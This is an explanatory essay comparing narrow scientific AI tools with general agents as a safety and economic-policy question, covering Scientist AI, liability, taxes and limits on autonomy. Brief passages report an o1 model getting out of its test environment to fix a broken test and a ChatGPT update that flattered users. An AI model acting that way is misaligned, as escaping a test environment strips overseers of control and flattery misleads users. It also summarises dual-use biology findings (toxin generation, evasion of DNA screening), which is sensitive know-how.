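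A user could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly asks it what someone with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer and reports what happened. The safety of the design therefore depends partly on who can use it and for what. The method is also unproven on a large scale. When Bengio and colleagues described it, researchers had tried its main techniques only on theories that covered particular fields and were short enough for a fairly small network to produce. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop the idea.

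Moving every chatbot researcher to projects like AlphaFold would not produce a Scientist AI, which needs broad knowledge. In fact, language models come closer to it at an early stage of their training. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, a model trained only to predict text has no goals. It usually acquires them when a company trains it further to follow instructions and please users. If they are right, commercial pressure adds risk mainly at this later stage, and a laboratory could stop before it. (They don't consider the earlier stage safe either, because a model that imitates people can also imitate their deceptions.)

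### Whether bounded systems can compete

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, once suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent would choose the route and then drive. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not settle for AI that only gives advice, for two reasons.

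People are slow. If human checks take up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. People may eventually make the results worse too. In chess tournaments where players could consult computers, strong humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

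The second is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some unknown dose, and a model has to find that dose to within one part in 1,000. With randomly chosen doses, it needs on the order of 1,000 results. If it can pick each dose and halve the remaining range every time, it needs about 10. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so Gwern reasons that the best agent should always be at least as good as the best tool.

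The market has mostly favored agents, as Gwern argued it would. Drexler expected general agents to offer no compelling value over a collection of services, but business agents now bring OpenAI and Anthropic much of their growth, and Google set up a special team because its own agents were behind. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that companies make their systems agentic because customers want it, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not anyone intends that. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

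Gwern's argument about speed is much weaker in laboratory science. If a program takes one minute to test and a programmer takes nine minutes to approve each change, skipping approval makes the work ten times faster. If an experiment takes three weeks and a biologist takes an hour to approve it, skipping approval saves 0.2% of the time. In Google's survey of scientists, physical experiments and data collection were the most common bottleneck, which suggests that many laboratories would save little time by giving up human approval.

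Gwern's argument about learning is also weaker against bounded systems than it first seems, because he uses "action" broadly. The term includes a network choosing which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. A protein model can make choices like these without acting outside the computer. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board. These cases show that choosing helps a system learn, but they are no reason to give it open-ended goals.

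Competition therefore seems likely to favour agents first in software, where tests are quick and waiting for a human is a serious disadvantage. Narrow tools should last longer where measurements are slow. This is reassuring for weather forecasting but less so for safety, because software is also where attackers can do harm quickly and from a distance.

### When the narrow tool is the danger

A narrow tool can be dangerous without any goals or autonomy. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described software that designed potential drugs and penalised likely toxicity. As an experiment, they changed it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They did not make any of the molecules. The software was bounded in the way Drexler favours, but its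 ability to predict toxicity could be used to find poisons as well as avoid them.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two risks in biology. Chatbots could enable more people to cause harm by explaining things that used to take training to understand. Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or genomes, could increase the worst harm an expert can cause. On this view, moving research from chatbots to design tools would exchange one risk for the other.

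Recent results make the risk from design tools more concrete. Companies that synthesize DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used design software to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. Screening programs missed many of them. Developers then updated the programs, which caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The same year, King and colleagues used the Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics can't.

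The developers of Evo 2 tried to limit misuse by leaving viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. They also let anyone download the model, which made it more valuable to science but made its safeguards easier to undo. Black and colleagues, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), found that further training on viruses that infect humans restored some of the missing ability.

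General models are also becoming a concern. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological and other weapons. General models and specialised tools may be most dangerous together. An agent that runs specialised tools for a biologist who couldn't use them before could do the same for someone who wants to cause harm, although that person would still need a laboratory and the skill to work in it.

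A tool's risk depends at least as much on its subject as on how narrow it is. A better weather model has few obvious uses as a weapon, but a system that designs viruses has some, even if it can do nothing else.

### What public release reveals

Supporters of commercial competition argue that it also makes AI safer. Hassabis thinks that millions of users discover things about a system that its developers would miss. The arithmetic supports him. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a laboratory that tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, the fault will appear about 100 times on the first day. Companies then have a reason to fix it, because customers leave products they can't trust.

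In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. Users complained, and the company withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Public release exposed the fault quickly, but OpenAI's wish to please users had probably helped cause it.

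Customers also complain mostly about harm to themselves. Ghosh and colleagues describe harm to people who never chose to use the product, such as women whose photographs other people turn into fake sexual images. This used to take technical skill, but with a chatbot it takes only a plain request. On the social network X, users could ask the chatbot Grok to undress the person in someone else's post. These users got what they wanted, so a company that listened only to its customers would see no problem. Lawmakers have been slow to respond, and Ghosh and colleagues note that Britain had to amend its Online Safety Act several times as new methods appeared.

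Release is even less useful for finding faults that are rare and very harmful, or that a system hides. Society can't learn from 100 attempts to make a weapon as safely as it can from 100 bad conversations about tax. Narrow tools often don't need public use to reveal their errors, since a blind test like the one for protein structures can find them before anyone relies on the tools.

### A toy example

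Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a company can build either a general system or a narrow scientific tool. The general system earns the company 10 and imposes an expected harm of 3 on everyone else. The tool earns only 4, because the company gives most of the results away, but the tool is worth 5 to others.

| | Company earns | Effect on others | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
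| General system, harm of 3 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| General system, harm of 0.5 | 10 | −0.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow tool | 4 | +5 | 9 |

The company chooses the general system whether the harm is 3 or 0.5. If the harm is 3, society would be better off with the tool, by 9 to 7. If the harm is 0.5, the general system is also better for society, by 9.5 to 9. The two are equally good for society when the harm is 1.

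Nobody knows whether the real harm is above or below 1. Suppose the harm of 3 comes from a disaster that would do 3,000 in harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 will put the expected harm at 0.3 and prefer the general system. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about an event that has never happened. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%, but the researchers have no past cases to check those opinions against.

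The other numbers are almost as uncertain. General systems also provide benefits that the company isn't paid for, such as when a free chatbot helps a student with her code. If those benefits are worth 2.5, the general system has the higher total value even with a harm of 3. A tool that designs viruses would also need a figure for harm. In the example, the company must choose one or the other, but society can have both and may gain more from them together than from either alone.

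### Matching the remedy to the problem

Two separate distortions affect the company's choice in the example. It doesn't pay for the harm it causes, and nobody pays it for the benefits it gives away. If the harm is 3, correcting only one of these changes nothing:

| Policy | Company earns from general system | Company earns from narrow tool | It builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | General system |
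| Charge of 3 for the harm | 7 | 4 | General system |
| Payment of 5 for the benefit | 10 | 9 | General system |
| Both | 7 | 9 | Narrow tool |

With both policies in place and a harm of only 0.5, the charge falls to 0.5 and the company builds the general system, as it should. The government has to estimate the harm and the benefit instead of deciding which technology is better, but that is nearly as hard.

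Liability is one way to charge for harm. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the harm of 3 is a 1% chance of losing 300, and the company is worth 50. Its expected payment is only 0.5, so even if the government also pays for the tool's benefits, the company earns more from the general system (9.5) than from the tool (9). Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it. Liability is also hard to apply to the attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre described, because the attackers are hard to identify and some of the models they use are free to download.

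A tax, like a price on carbon, could charge for harm in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman study this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many sectors of the economy can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, but some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to give it up, so it is best to adopt it gradually.

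A simplified version shows why. Suppose immediate adoption brings a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a disaster costing 120, for an expected total of −2. If waiting reduces the gain to 9 but reveals whether the disaster would happen, society can reject the technology if it is unsafe. It then has a 90% chance of gaining 9, for an expected total of 8.1. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. A tax at the same rate in every sector helps but is generally not enough, because a mistake does more harm in some sectors than in others. Their model covers the use of a technology, not the direction of research. But slower adoption would shrink the market for general systems, which would give researchers less incentive to work on them.

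Prizes, grants and public computing help compensate developers of narrow tools for benefits that the market doesn't pay for. As with orphan drugs and advance market commitments, the best form of support depends on what is missing, which for many tools is data rather than chips. This support makes general systems safer only where a subsidised tool does a job that an agent would otherwise have done. Funding biological design tools without also funding better DNA screening could increase the risk from misuse.

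Limits on autonomy reduce the harm directly. Suppose that requiring human approval for important actions cuts the general system's earnings from 10 to 8.5 and its expected harm from 3 to 0.5. The total for society, earnings minus harm, rises from 7 to 8. The company won't accept the limit voluntarily, because it loses 1.5. But if it has to pay for the harm, it earns 8 with the limit and 7 without it, so it has good reason to adopt the limit itself. The limit would encourage researchers to build general systems that act less, which is close to what Bengio wants, rather than return to narrow tools.

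Regulation can also favour general systems over specialised ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act places more restrictions on some specialised systems than on general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes. Aguirre's proposed caps on computing power could restrict leading language models without affecting scientific models, since even the largest scientific models have needed far less computing power to train. However, the cap would have to keep falling as better training methods produced more capable systems with the same computing power.

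On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This would restrict how capable AI becomes but not what kinds of AI companies develop, so a company below the limit could still put all its researchers on general agents and none on scientific tools.

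The suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, also doesn't account for whether the model acts. A Scientist AI that only answered questions might reach the limit before a less knowledgeable agent with access to a company's computers. In a related objection, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for reaching goals. If he is right, a safety limit based on this measure would give laboratories another reason to build agents.
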